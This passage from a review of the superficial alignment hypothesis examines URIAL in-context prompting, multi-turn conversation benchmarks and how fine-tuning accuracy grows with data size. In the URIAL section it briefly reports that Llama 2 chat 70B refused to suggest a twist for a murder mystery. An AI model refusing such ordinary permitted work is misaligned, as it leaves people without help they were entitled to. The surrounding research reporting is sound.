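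Other studies of reasoning models also find small but important differences. On the small model Qwen3-0.6B, *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) traces the main disagreement between base and reasoning versions to about 8% of tokens, mostly early choices about how to plan the solution. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applies Lin and colleagues' method to newly trained models on mathematics and reasoning tasks. In one model, 78.9% of positions were unshifted and 5.5% were shifted, close to the 2023 figures, but the paper attributes much of the shift from SFT to content as well as presentation.

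A token that looks purely stylistic can change how a model works out its answer. "To" is among the frequently shifted tokens in all three of Lin and colleagues' pairs of base and aligned models. In examples from *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, an opening such as "To find" led the model to work through a problem in order and reach correct answers more consistently.

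The differences are sometimes less sparse. *Sparse but Critical* found that SFT changed many more positions than reinforcement learning. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) steered base models at selected tokens towards the behaviour of reasoning models. This closed about 76% of the gap to models trained with reinforcement learning alone, but could not fully reproduce models trained on a stronger model's reasoning traces.

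### The URIAL prompt

The second half of the 2023 study was a prompt called URIAL, short for "Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment". It begins with a system prompt, adopted from Llama 2 chat, that describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Three questions with example answers follow: how to torture a friend who stole money, how a detective can get a confession without violating the suspect's rights, and what the common types of renewable energy are. The whole prompt is 1,011 tokens long.

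"Restyled" refers to the example answers. Lin and colleagues noticed that people often disliked even error-free responses from a base model, and that ChatGPT often answered in lists. So the two ordinary answers in URIAL open with a greeting, give a numbered list with a short heading for each item, and close with a friendly summary. The refusal expresses sympathy and suggests talking to someone or reporting the theft.

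The URIAL evaluation used 1,000 test instructions, mainly from AlpacaEval and LIMA's test set, with some from MT-Bench and two safety collections. GPT-4 scored responses to the 800 ordinary instructions from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored responses to the other 200 for safety. Averaged over all six measures, the base model Llama 2 7B scored 2.90 with a bare template, 3.18 with three plainly written examples and 4.33 with URIAL, while Llama 2 chat 7B scored 4.47. Two stronger base models scored higher with URIAL than their tuned versions did. Mistral 7B scored 4.63 against 4.44 for Mistral 7B Instruct, and Llama 2 70B scored 4.74 against 4.67 for Llama 2 chat 70B (both 70B models were in compressed form).

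Human annotators compared responses to 100 of the instructions. They judged URIAL and the aligned model equally good in 71% of comparisons on Mistral and 75% on Llama 2 70B, and otherwise preferred URIAL about twice as often as the aligned model. The aligned models sometimes failed on requests that their base models answered properly with URIAL. For example, Llama 2 chat 70B refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery, and Mistral 7B Instruct denied that Facebook had changed its name.

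The rise from 2.90 to 4.33 is strong evidence that Llama 2 7B could already write decent answers, since three examples cannot have taught it much about the world. The evidence that prompting matches post-training is weaker. Three of the six scores measure clarity, depth and engagement, and Lin and colleagues modelled their examples on the style of ChatGPT, which belongs to the same family as the judges. Mistral 7B Instruct was also fairly easy to match, because it had SFT but no preference tuning. Lin and colleagues also wrote that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still need tuning.

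### URIAL on a standard benchmark

MT-Bench supplied only 8% of the original test. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) used the whole benchmark and more base models, including the base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had let the team use. In each row below, the tuned model is the developer's own release. The scores are out of 10 and cover only the first question of each conversation. URIAL did much worse on follow-up questions.

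| Base model | With URIAL | Tuned version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.75 | 7.14 | −1.39 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | +0.24 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | +0.18 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | −1.07 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 8.28 | 8.78 | −0.50 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | −1.45 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | −1.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | −1.32 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | −1.00 |

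URIAL won only on Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues had used in their study. Those wins are small for a test of 80 questions, while most of the losses are a point or more. An unfair set-up probably doesn't explain the losses, because most of the URIAL scores come from Lin and colleagues' own code repository. The prompt was also a newer version, which kept the renewable energy example but replaced the other two with a word problem from GSM8K and instructions for deep-frying a turkey.

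The gap varied by subject. With URIAL, Llama 3.1 8B scored 3.25 on mathematics and 4.35 on coding, while the tuned version scored 6.50 and 6.40. On the humanities, it scored 9.00 against the tuned version's 9.80. These figures average both turns, so the weak follow-up answers lower them. A prompt that teaches style seems to work best where style matters most, though GPT-4 assigned all of these scores and they do not measure accuracy.

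### What the prompt contributes

Part of URIAL's success came from its text-generation settings rather than its examples. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token, and a repetition penalty makes tokens less likely once they have appeared. URIAL's code set the temperature to zero and the penalty to 1.15. With these settings, Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on MT-Bench's first questions without examples and 7.00 with URIAL's prompt. The model's tuned version scored 8.06, so the prompt closed only about a quarter of the remaining gap.

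This finding supports one part of the superficial alignment hypothesis and weakens another. A base model needs even less help to give a reasonable answer than Lin and colleagues thought. But its score depended heavily on temperature, while the tuned model did about equally well at every setting tried. Zhao and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reshapes the token probabilities so that even fairly random sampling produces good text. The share of unshifted tokens doesn't measure this benefit, because a token can be the base model's first choice and still have a low probability.

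To find out what the examples do, Zhao and colleagues removed or scrambled parts of them:

| What the prompt contains | Mistral 7B v0.2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Three questions without answers | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Three answers without questions | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Questions with each other's answers | 5.04 | 5.69 |
| Questions with random answers from the same category | 6.24 | 6.26 |
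| Questions with random answers from other categories | 4.13 | 3.73 |
| Questions with the correct answers | 6.99 | 6.95 |

Answers on their own worked almost as well as complete examples, which fits the view that the prompt mainly gives the model a sample of how an assistant writes. URIAL's written rules for the assistant made no clear difference. The mismatched pairs show that content matters too. Earlier research on classification and multiple choice had found that random labels in the examples barely hurt. In these tests, however, a wrong answer was usually worse than no example, and an answer in the wrong style was worse still. The damage grew with the number of examples. When Zhao and colleagues used six examples and paired each question with the answer to a neighbouring one, Llama 3.1 8B scored 2.13, close to the minimum of 1.

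### More examples and better ones

Newer base models accept much longer prompts, which can hold more than three examples. Lin and colleagues had tried eight and saw little overall benefit. Zhao and colleagues tried up to about 50 on Mistral 7B v0.2 and 250 on Llama 3.1 8B, drawing them at random from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 questions and answers written by GPT-4 Turbo. Scores rose up to about 20 examples, then levelled off, with no clear gain beyond 30. On Llama 3.1 8B, they declined slightly after 100.

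Results were similar on AlpacaEval 2.0, which has ten times as many instructions. Llama 3.1 8B's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 3.0% with no examples, 11.6% with three, 15.1% with ten and 15.5% with fifty. By contrast, other research that Zhao and colleagues cite found that many examples in a prompt clearly help with translation, summarisation and classification. They suspect that a model can infer a response style from its prompt but gets too weak a signal to learn much more from additional examples.

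The superficial alignment hypothesis would predict an early plateau, since a few examples should be enough to convey a style. But if the two models differed only in style, the plateau should be near the tuned model's score, and it was well below that.

Choosing the examples carefully helped more than adding them at random. Zhao and colleagues tried each of 100 SkillMix examples as a fourth example after URIAL's three and kept the one with the best MT-Bench score. They then searched for a fifth and a sixth in the same way. The fourth example raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 6.95 to 7.61, and the next two raised it to 7.81, within half a point of the tuned version. Mistral 7B v0.2's score rose from 7.00 to 7.52 with the fourth example but did not improve with the fifth or sixth.

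These scores are somewhat inflated because the search used the same questions as the final test, although with a different judge. On AlpacaEval, which the search did not use, Llama 3.1 8B's win rate rose only from 7.3% to between 8.2% and 8.6%. Ten random SkillMix examples, without URIAL's three, did far better on AlpacaEval, so a prompt that is nearly optimal for one benchmark can be a poor choice for another.

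### Prompting or fine-tuning on the same examples

Comparing a prompted base model with a released assistant mixes the effect of the method with the effect of the amount of data, because the developer used far more examples than would fit in a prompt. Zhao and colleagues separated the two by also fine-tuning each base model on SkillMix, using as few as 3 and as many as 4,000 examples.

On Mistral 7B v0.2, prompting and fine-tuning gave almost identical first-turn scores up to 50 examples, the most that would fit in the prompt. Fine-tuning kept improving with more examples. On Llama 3.1 8B, prompting was better from 3 to 30 examples and reached its best score with 20 to 30, which fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match. Prompting is a sensible choice for someone with a few dozen good examples and a single-question task, but fine-tuning was clearly better on follow-up questions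 with both models.

Example quality mattered for both methods. Random examples from Evol-Instruct, an older and larger dataset, gave markedly worse results than examples from SkillMix, whether used in the prompt or for training.

In the experiment, small-data alignment did better than in-context alignment. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples nearly closed the gap to the released models on MT-Bench, but this result, like LIMA's, is based on a judge's scores.

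The two methods also change a model's predictions in different ways. Zhao and colleagues measured how much each method changed Mistral 7B v0.2's next-token probabilities along 25 SkillMix responses. With URIAL in the prompt, the probabilities differed substantially from the plain base model's for the first few tokens, then hardly at all. After fine-tuning on three examples, the difference persisted throughout the response, and after 4,000 examples it was larger. Here too the models were given good text from another source, which may make the prompt's effect look more short-lived than it is when the model generates its own text.

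This may help explain the weakness on mathematics. In *Sparse but Critical*, the gains came from changes spread throughout the solution, and the first few produced only part of them. A prompt that mostly affects how a response begins could miss the rest of the gains. The connection is plausible but not established, because the two studies used different models and different kinds of training.

### Newer base models

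URIAL did as well as post-training on two of the older base models but clearly worse on every Llama 3 model. This is partly because the tuned versions improved between releases, while the base models prompted with URIAL improved little or got worse. From Llama 2 70B to Llama 3 70B, the first-turn score with URIAL rose only from 7.61 to 7.71, while the tuned version's score rose from 7.37 to 8.96. From Mistral 7B v0.1 to v0.2, the tuned version gained 0.75 points and the prompted base model lost 0.50.

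The prompt may also suit older models better. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the best examples vary from one base model to another, and that nobody chose URIAL's examples for the later models. Two results support this: the examples they selected for Mistral 7B v0.2 had mixed effects on other models, and a single extra example produced a large gain on Llama 3.1 8B. Still, base models with the selected prompts did not perform as well as the tuned versions, and age cannot be the whole explanation, since the older Llama 2 7B already trailed by 1.39 points.

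Ponce and Etchegoyhen (2025), in *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning*, tested base models from 2024 on Lin and colleagues' instructions, where the URIAL prompt had first done well. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 3.85 with URIAL and 4.62 after tuning on the five scores other than safety. The widest gap was in depth, at 3.16 against 4.51, but factuality was also lower with URIAL, at 4.02 against 4.57. On EuroLLM 9B, a model built for European languages, the two methods were almost level, at 4.27 and 4.29.

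Preference tuning can explain only part of the difference. Ponce and Etchegoyhen suggest it as a possible explanation because the tuned Llama models had it and the EuroLLM models did not. The gap is 0.75 points wider for Llama than for EuroLLM. Of that, 0.33 comes from Llama's higher score after tuning, which preference tuning may well have caused. The other 0.42 arises because the Llama 3.1 8B base model responded less well to the prompt than the EuroLLM base model, and neither had any preference tuning.

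More examples narrowed the gap here as well. With twelve examples instead of three, Llama 3.1 8B's deficit in English fell from 0.76 to 0.48, and EuroLLM 9B moved slightly ahead of its tuned version. With 24, the smaller EuroLLM model's answers got much worse, probably because the prompt used up most of its 4,096-token context window.

Prompting was less reliable on small models and in languages other than English. Llama 3.2 1B scored 2.70 with URIAL and 4.20 after tuning, and 13.4% of its prompted responses were unusable because they never ended or contained unrequested code. On EuroLLM 9B, prompting nearly matched tuning in English but scored 0.36 lower in Spanish and 0.32 lower in French. In Basque, a version of Llama 3.1 8B with extra training on that language scored 3.99 with the prompt and 4.57 after tuning.

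*RIDE* (2025) reports a more favourable result, using prompts built from restyled examples that were selected by analysing what makes examples effective. With these prompts, the base version of Mistral 7B v0.1 beat Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 on all three of the study's datasets. But URIAL had already done well against that tuned model, so the result is little evidence that better prompts can match the stronger post-training of later releases.

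Base models have changed since these tests. Olmo 3, which saw instruction data in mid-training, might respond better to a short prompt than Llama 3.1 does. That would make prompting more useful in practice, but it would be weaker support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, because mid-training would already have supplied some of the instruction training that the prompt is supposed to replace.

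## Multi-turn dialogue

Suppose someone planning a dinner mentions a nut allergy, asks for a menu, has the model swap the main course, and then writes, "Actually, go back to the first one, but make it cheaper." The model has to work out what "the first one" means and restore it while still avoiding nuts and keeping the other changes. If one of its earlier replies was wrong, it has to notice and correct the mistake. *MultiChallenge* (2025), a benchmark of such conversations, tests four skills: following instructions from the first message, using what users have mentioned about themselves, editing through several versions, and staying consistent with earlier replies.

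LIMA's 1,000 examples and URIAL's three each consist of a single question and answer. But pre-training text includes plenty of multi-turn dialogue, such as forum threads and interviews. If the superficial alignment hypothesis is right, a base model should need little help to hold a conversation.

### LIMA's ten conversations

Zhou and colleagues held ten live conversations with LIMA and graded every reply. LIMA was surprisingly coherent and referred back to earlier messages, but within three exchanges it had failed to do what the user asked in six of the ten. In one conversation, LIMA wrote about watching the Apollo 11 landing and said Neil Armstrong took the first step on the Moon, but in a rewrite it changed Armstrong to Buzz Aldrin. When the user asked for a one-sentence summary, it mostly repeated its opening line.

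The team then wrote ten dialogues, adapted another 20 from Stack Exchange comment chains, and fine-tuned the base model again on all 1,030 examples. In ten new conversations with the same prompts, failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. The new version was significantly better in seven conversations and tied in three.

This result supports two conclusions. One is that 1,000 good single-turn examples were not enough, because the model trained on them failed on more than a third of its replies in conversation. Zhou and colleagues draw the other, that 30 dialogues are too few to teach a model to converse, so the ability must come from pre-training. Both conclusions can hold if a small dataset can be enough only when it covers each kind of use.

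The sample is tiny, but seven wins and no losses would be unlikely if the training dialogues made no difference. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain because one bad reply can make the next one worse, and a model that failed once in 46 replies could easily have a true failure rate several times higher. The conversations averaged only four or five replies, and Zhou and colleagues did not run them with a fully post-trained model for comparison.

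### Follow-up questions to a prompted base model

Zhao and colleagues also report second-turn scores on MT-Bench, for the follow-up questions that a model answers with its first answer still in view:

| Base model | With URIAL | Tuned version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.91 | 5.91 | −2.00 |
| Llama 2 70B | 6.61 | 7.03 | −0.42 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 5.86 | 6.39 | −0.53 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 5.55 | 7.21 | −1.66 |
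| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.14 | 8.25 | −1.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.65 | 7.42 | −2.77 |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.09 | 8.51 | −3.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.31 | 7.73 | −2.42 |
| GPT-4 | 5.04 | 9.03 | −3.99 |

On follow-up questions, the tuned version scored higher than URIAL for every base model, including the two where URIAL had scored higher on the first question. The gap was largest for GPT-4. Its base model scored almost three points lower on follow-up questions than on first questions, while the released model scored about the same on both.

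Adding more single-turn examples to the prompt improved the first answers but made the follow-up answers worse. With enough examples, the second-turn score fell below that of a base model with no examples. Fine-tuning on more examples from the same dataset instead raised second-turn scores, and with the most data Mistral 7B v0.2 almost matched its released version.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that a prompted model copies the style of its examples too closely. The prompt's layout may explain this. URIAL's three example questions appear one after another under identical headings, and none depends on the one before. A user's follow-up arrives under the same heading, so the model may follow the pattern and treat it as another unrelated question. More single-turn examples strengthen that pattern.

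Fine-tuning does not put unrelated questions before the user's conversation, so the only earlier exchange in the model's context is the one the follow-up is about. The model can then combine the assistant's manner with what it learned about connected text in pre-training. This account fits the results, but the study did not test it directly. LIMA's failures also show that fine-tuning on single-turn data only partly carries over to conversation.

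If the lack of follow-ups in the prompt is the problem, adding some should help. Zhao and colleagues extended URIAL's examples to two turns, and separately added two-turn examples based on SkillMix, with follow-ups and answers written by GPT-4o. Some prompts also had a label separating the single-turn examples from the two-turn ones. The second-turn scores were:

| Prompt | Mistral 7B v0.2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
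|---|---|---|
| No examples | 5.68 | 5.17 |
| URIAL | 5.55 | 5.31 |
| URIAL extended to two turns | 5.68 | 6.44 |
| URIAL and three two-turn examples | 5.88 | 6.43 |
| The same with labels | 6.31 | 6.71 |
| URIAL and six two-turn examples | 5.89 | 6.26 |
| The same with labels | 5.78 | 6.33 |
| Tuned version, no prompt | 7.21 | 7.73 |

The best prompt closed a little over half of the gap on Llama 3.1 8B and a little under half on Mistral 7B v0.2. Six two-turn examples were no better than three.

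### Fully post-trained models also get lost

A high second-turn score on MT-Bench is a modest achievement. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi et al., 2025) calls such tests "episodic" because each turn is a subtask that a judge can grade separately. Real users often start with a vague request and add details later, so the model has to combine several messages to solve one problem.

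Laban and colleagues tested models in multi-turn dialogue by splitting 600 benchmark tasks into pieces. In one task, the model must work out how long Jay will need to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then adds one fact per message. GPT-4o-mini played the user and chose which fact to reveal next. The conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the facts ran out, so an early wrong answer did not count against the model if it later got the answer right.

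All 15 models in the test were released assistants, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, they scored 39% lower in these conversations than when they received the original task in one message. When they received the same pieces as a bulleted list in a single message, they kept 95% of their original score, so splitting the task into pieces did little harm by itself.

The team ran each task ten times per model to see how much the scores $S$ varied. They define aptitude $A$ as the 90th percentile of the scores, which represents a good run, and unreliability $U$ as the distance from there down to the 10th percentile:

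$$A = \mathrm{P}_{90}(S), \qquad U = \mathrm{P}_{90}(S) - \mathrm{P}_{10}(S)$$

In multi-turn conversation, the models' aptitude fell by 16% and their unreliability more than doubled. Scores from good and bad runs on the same task differed by about 50 points on average. The models could often still solve the problem, but whether they did depended heavily on how the conversation went.

Laban and colleagues attribute this to several behaviors. Models attempt a full answer too early and fill the gaps with assumptions, then keep the wrong answer when the missing facts arrive. They also give too much weight to the first and last messages, and write long replies that introduce further assumptions. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others, and their replies were 33% longer. Repeating every earlier detail in each new message raised GPT-4o's average on four tasks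 from 59.1 to only 65.3, compared with 93.0 for the original single message.

Revealing one fact per message is artificial, and Laban and colleagues concede that it can seem adversarial. But GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became unreliable even when the researchers split tasks into just two messages. The simulated users were also unusually cooperative, since they never changed their minds or left out a needed fact. The researchers therefore think real conversations probably go worse.

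Every model in the study had full post-training, so the results cannot show whether a small-data model would do worse. They do show that extensive post-training does not guarantee success in conversation. The same models could solve most of these problems when given all the facts at once, which fits the idea that alignment consists of bringing out existing abilities.

### Results from 2026

Newer models cope better with details that arrive late, at least in some tests. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) gave GPT 5.5 grade-school mathematics problems in several forms. It scored 99.0% with everything in one message and 96.0% when the user revealed some details in two later messages. It scored 97.0% when the user twice corrected a detail, but only 87.5% when the user twice moved on to a related problem. It scored 80.5% when the conversation included two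 of each kind of change.

Models struggle partly because they lose track of what the user currently wants. After two changes of task, GPT 5.1 stated the current request correctly only 82% of the time. Restating the full request at every turn raised GPT 5.5's score on database queries where the task changed from 65% to 75%, still below its 80% on single messages. Software engineering results varied widely between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 86% to 84%, while GPT 5.1 fell from 72% to zero, largely because it ran out of tool calls.

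Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found much larger losses in a test that split tasks more finely. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* adapted 414 of Laban and colleagues' tasks and tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Average accuracy was 91.7% in a single message and 55.4% in conversation. It fell further, to 47.4%, when the user suggested a change and then rejected it. For example, a customer buying four bags might consider buying two, then decide to keep the original order. The correct answer is still based on four bags, but 60% of the new errors after a rejection contained the rejected detail.

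The losses depended strongly on the task. On code, GPT-5.6 Luna fell only from 96% to 93% when the details came gradually, but on database queries it fell from 94% to 43%. Chen, Chen and colleagues suggest that recent progress in conversational and agentic coding may explain the better result on code. If so, post-training helped with one kind of conversation without carrying over to others.

Long conversations cause problems even in coding. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tests six models on 542 tasks whose requirements build up over eight turns. In 40% to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model, behaviour that had worked earlier broke, and later turns rarely restored it. Several turns can also help by breaking a large job into steps. In *FronTalk* (2026), a test of building web pages through conversation, GPT-4o did better over several turns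 than with a single request, while Qwen3-Coder-480B did worse.

Real follow-up questions give similar results. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses questions from patients, GPT-5's average score, as graded by a model judge, fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next. Some of that drop may be because the follow-ups were harder.

Scores on MultiChallenge have risen since its release, when every frontier model scored below 50% despite near-perfect results on older multi-turn tests. In March 2026, Scale Labs' *MultiChallenge Update* (Gupta and Siegel, 2026) ranked Gemini 3 Pro first with 65.67 and GPT 5.1 Thinking second with 63.41, 0.22 points above GPT 5 Thinking. The improvement since 2025 is hard to measure exactly because the update also revised about 54 tasks and changed the judge.

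### Training for conversation

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that these failures come from misreading what the user wants, not from a lack of ability. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) takes a similar view and suggests that ordinary post-training leaves the problem in place because it usually rewards the next response. This encourages a model to give a complete answer immediately, even when it should wait or ask a question.

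Reinforcement learning over whole conversations seems the natural remedy, and several groups have tried it. Chen, Wu and Leskovec point to two difficulties. The reward often comes only at the end, so it is hard to tell which earlier replies deserve credit or blame. Training also requires generating complete conversations, which takes a lot of compute when they are long.

Their alternative uses the model as its own teacher. It begins with SFT on conversations in which the assistant waits or asks for missing facts, then gives one of the model's own correct single-message solutions. In the second stage, a frozen copy of the original model receives all the facts in one message, while the copy being trained receives them over a conversation that includes its own replies. Training brings the trained copy's token probabilities for the final answer closer to the frozen copy's.

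On split mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct improved from 44.7% to 55.6% with SFT alone and to 71.7% with both stages, about the same as the 71.5% it scored when given all the facts at once. Across five released models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the method recovered 75% to 100% of the performance lost when problems were split, but it lowered the smallest model's score on single messages by 7.6 points.

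Prompting was much less dependable, even with models that had gone through full post-training. Telling a model to wait until the user had given every necessary fact raised Phi-4's score from 61.2% to 67.9% but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's to 31.3%.

After the mathematics training, a few more examples adapted the models to other tasks. With 45 to 67 examples of final answers, Llama 3.1 8B's score on split requests for software commands rose from 45.0% to 84.9%. This resembles LIMA's result with 30 dialogues, but these models had already had full post-training and the mathematics training. For two of the other models, part of the gain came from learning the required output format.

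Users who change their minds are harder to train for. Chen, Chen and colleagues used a similar self-teaching method on four models, with at most 500 source tasks in each of four subjects. Self-teaching raised average accuracy from 40.3% to 51.1%, while SFT raised it to 47.4%. But when the user had rejected a change, self-teaching reached only 38.6%, slightly below the 39.1% from SFT.

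## How accuracy grows with the number of examples

If about a thousand examples are enough, a model's score should rise over the first few hundred and then stay flat as more are added. Researchers can check this by fine-tuning the same base model on 100, 1,000, 10,000 examples and so on, and testing each version. The result depends on the test, since the Vicuna models' MMLU scores kept improving after their MT-Bench scores had levelled off.

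### Saturation of format and of accuracy

Let $S(D)$ be the score of a model fine-tuned on $D$ examples. The score has reached saturation at $D^*$ if no larger training set beats it by more than a small tolerance $\varepsilon$:

$$S(D) \le S(D^*) + \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } D > D^*$$

The tolerance is needed because test scores are noisy. If a model gets half the questions right on a 100-question test, its score has a standard error of five points, so a two-point gain is weak evidence of improvement. Nobody can try every larger training set, so a claim of saturation only covers sizes up to the largest one tested.

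A model can learn the format of a task from far fewer examples than it needs to become accurate. It has learned GSM8K's format once it reliably writes sub-questions and short calculations, then hash marks before the final number, but an answer in that format can still contain a wrong digit in one of the calculations.

### The power-law fits

Raghavendra and colleagues measured how accuracy grows with the number of training examples in the base models of Llama 2 (7B, 13B and 70B), Llama 3 (8B and 70B) and Mistral 7B. They trained on 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, or until a dataset ran out, updating all the weights over three epochs. They then tested the models with no examples in the prompt.

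The team used GSM8K for mathematics and SubQA for multi-step questions. For coding, they trained on StarCoder Self-Align and tested on HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval. For instruction following, they trained models on either Conifer, whose prompts combine several constraints, or Dolly, which has plainer questions such as how to start running. They tested both groups on IFEval, where a program can check whether a model followed the instructions.

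The team fitted each set of scores with a power law,

$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

where $P$ is accuracy in percent and $D$ is the number of examples. The constant $a$ sets the height of the curve and $b$ its steepness, with a larger $b$ meaning a flatter curve. Doubling the data always multiplies accuracy by $2^{1/b}$.

For Llama 3 8B in mathematics, $a$ is 19.47 and $b$ is 7.66. With 1,000 examples the formula gives

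$$P = 19.47 \times 1{,}000^{1/7.66} \approx 48\%$$

which is close to the 46.5% that the team measured when comparing this model with one trained on LIMA's data. Each doubling raises accuracy by a factor of 1.095, or 9.5%. Starting from 48%, that is about 4.5 percentage points.

The same calculation for all five training sets, again on Llama 3 8B, gives:

| Training set | $b$ | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | Full set | Gain per doubling |
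|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 7.66 | 35.5% | 48.0% | 62.4% (7,500) | 9.5% |
| SubQA (multi-step questions) | 7.77 | 20.9% | 28.1% | 31.9% (2,700) | 9.3% |
| StarCoder Self-Align (coding) | 23.43 | 33.0% | 36.4% | 40.2% (10,000) | 3.0% |
| Conifer (instructions) | 11.90 | 45.7% | 55.5% | 63.5% (5,000) | 6.0% |
| Dolly (instructions) | 21.12 | 38.5% | 42.9% | 48.8% (15,000) | 3.3% |

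The mathematics result is strong evidence that 1,000 examples are not enough for that task, since the rest of the training set adds another 14 points. The coding result is much weaker evidence. On this model, going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples adds less than four points, or about six of the 164 problems in HumanEval+, although the paper's abstract lists coding alongside mathematics as a skill that follows the power law. A defender of small-data alignment could reasonably say that coding had nearly saturated.

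Coding accuracy rose more steeply on the weaker base models. Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose by about a tenth with each doubling of the examples, but only from 7.5% at 100 examples to 14.4% at 10,000.

The SubQA test is small, so its curve is only a rough guide. The formula gives 28% accuracy at 1,000 examples, but accuracy was 36% in the comparison with LIMA's data.

### Which errors disappear

To find out what the extra examples improved, Raghavendra and colleagues collected the wrong answers that Llama 3 models gave on GSM8K and SubQA before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full training set. GPT-4o checked each answer for formatting and reasoning errors, and the mathematics answers for calculation errors too. Each type of error was checked separately, so a mathematics answer could have all three.

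Format errors mostly vanished by 100 examples, while reasoning and calculation errors kept falling as the training set grew. A developer who glanced at the 100-example model's answers would see neat step-by-step solutions and might conclude that it was ready, although it got nearly two thirds of the problems wrong, according to the fitted curve.

The different shapes of these declines are good evidence that format saturates first. The paper also reports that reasoning errors closely track total mistakes, with an $r^2$ of 0.98 in mathematics. This adds little, because format errors track the total almost as closely, with an $r^2$ of 0.93, and any two counts that both fall across a few models will correlate.

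The labels, all produced by GPT-4o, have weaknesses. The prompt for finding reasoning errors in mathematics included the information that the response was incorrect, while the format prompt did not. This may have made GPT-4o more likely to find faults in the reasoning. "Format" in mathematics meant only an explanation followed by the hash marks and a final answer, so the result does not cover tone or other aspects of style.

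### Limits of the fits

The formulas for mathematics give accuracies above 100% beyond about 280,000 examples for Llama 3 8B and about 30,000 for Llama 3 70B. This is impossible, so the fits describe only the range that the team measured.

A log-linear curve, in which each doubling of the examples adds a fixed number of points instead of a fixed percentage, would fit that range about as well, and a handful of measurements cannot show which is right. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) found log-linear growth in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, where they trained LLaMA and Llama 2 models on between 1/32 of GSM8K's training set and all of it. If a log-linear curve passes through the power law's values for Llama 3 8B at 100 and 7,500 examples, the two curves differ by only two points at 1,000 examples, but the log-linear one does not reach 100%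 until about 3 million examples.

The two studies also reached different conclusions about stronger models. Yuan and colleagues found that better base models gain less from each doubling of the data, whereas Raghavendra and colleagues report that larger models improve faster as data grows. However, Raghavendra's group trained fewer versions of the 70B models.

The power law also fails at the low end, because it predicts zero accuracy with no examples. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) reports that the base version of Llama 3 8B solved 54.7% of GSM8K with a prompt and no fine-tuning. By the power law, a fine-tuned model needs about 2,700 training examples to match that without worked examples in its prompt. Much of the early improvement on the curve may therefore come from recovering an ability that a good prompt would also have brought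 out. This matters less for weak models. Llama 2 7B scored only 14.6% when prompted, and Yuan and colleagues found that better models need more training data before fine-tuning beats prompting.

The same arithmetic study gives a score of 77.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct, Meta's released assistant. That is 15 points above the fitted score after 7,500 examples made for this task. The gap is approximate because the prompts and settings differed, but both models share a base model and the comparison favours full post-training.

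Accuracy at a given number of examples depends heavily on the training and testing recipe. Three studies fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on roughly 7,500 GSM8K problems. Raghavendra and colleagues' fitted curve gives an accuracy of about 21%, while Yuan and colleagues measured 41.6%, and Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Common 7B Language Models Already Possess Strong Math Capabilities*, measured 50.2%. The 21% figure may be low partly because Raghavendra and colleagues generated answers with a repetition penalty, which could hurt in arithmetic, where a solution has to reuse the same numbers. All three studies found that accuracy was still rising at the end of the training set.

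Some of the rise may come from longer training. Raghavendra and colleagues used batches of 2 examples for the smallest training sets and 16 for the largest, so three epochs take 150 weight updates on 100 examples and about 1,400 on 7,500. Studies that separate the effect of more examples from that of more updates have given mixed results. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) kept the number of updates fixed and found that, for long reasoning traces, repeating fewer examples worked better than training once on more. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) used data from business customers to compare repeated passes over 5,000 examples with the same amount of training on 10,000. The larger set gave a lower loss on held-out examples in all 12 comparisons.

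Finally, the power-law study used only SFT. Its curves cannot show how much preference tuning or reinforcement learning would have added at each point.

### Up to a million examples

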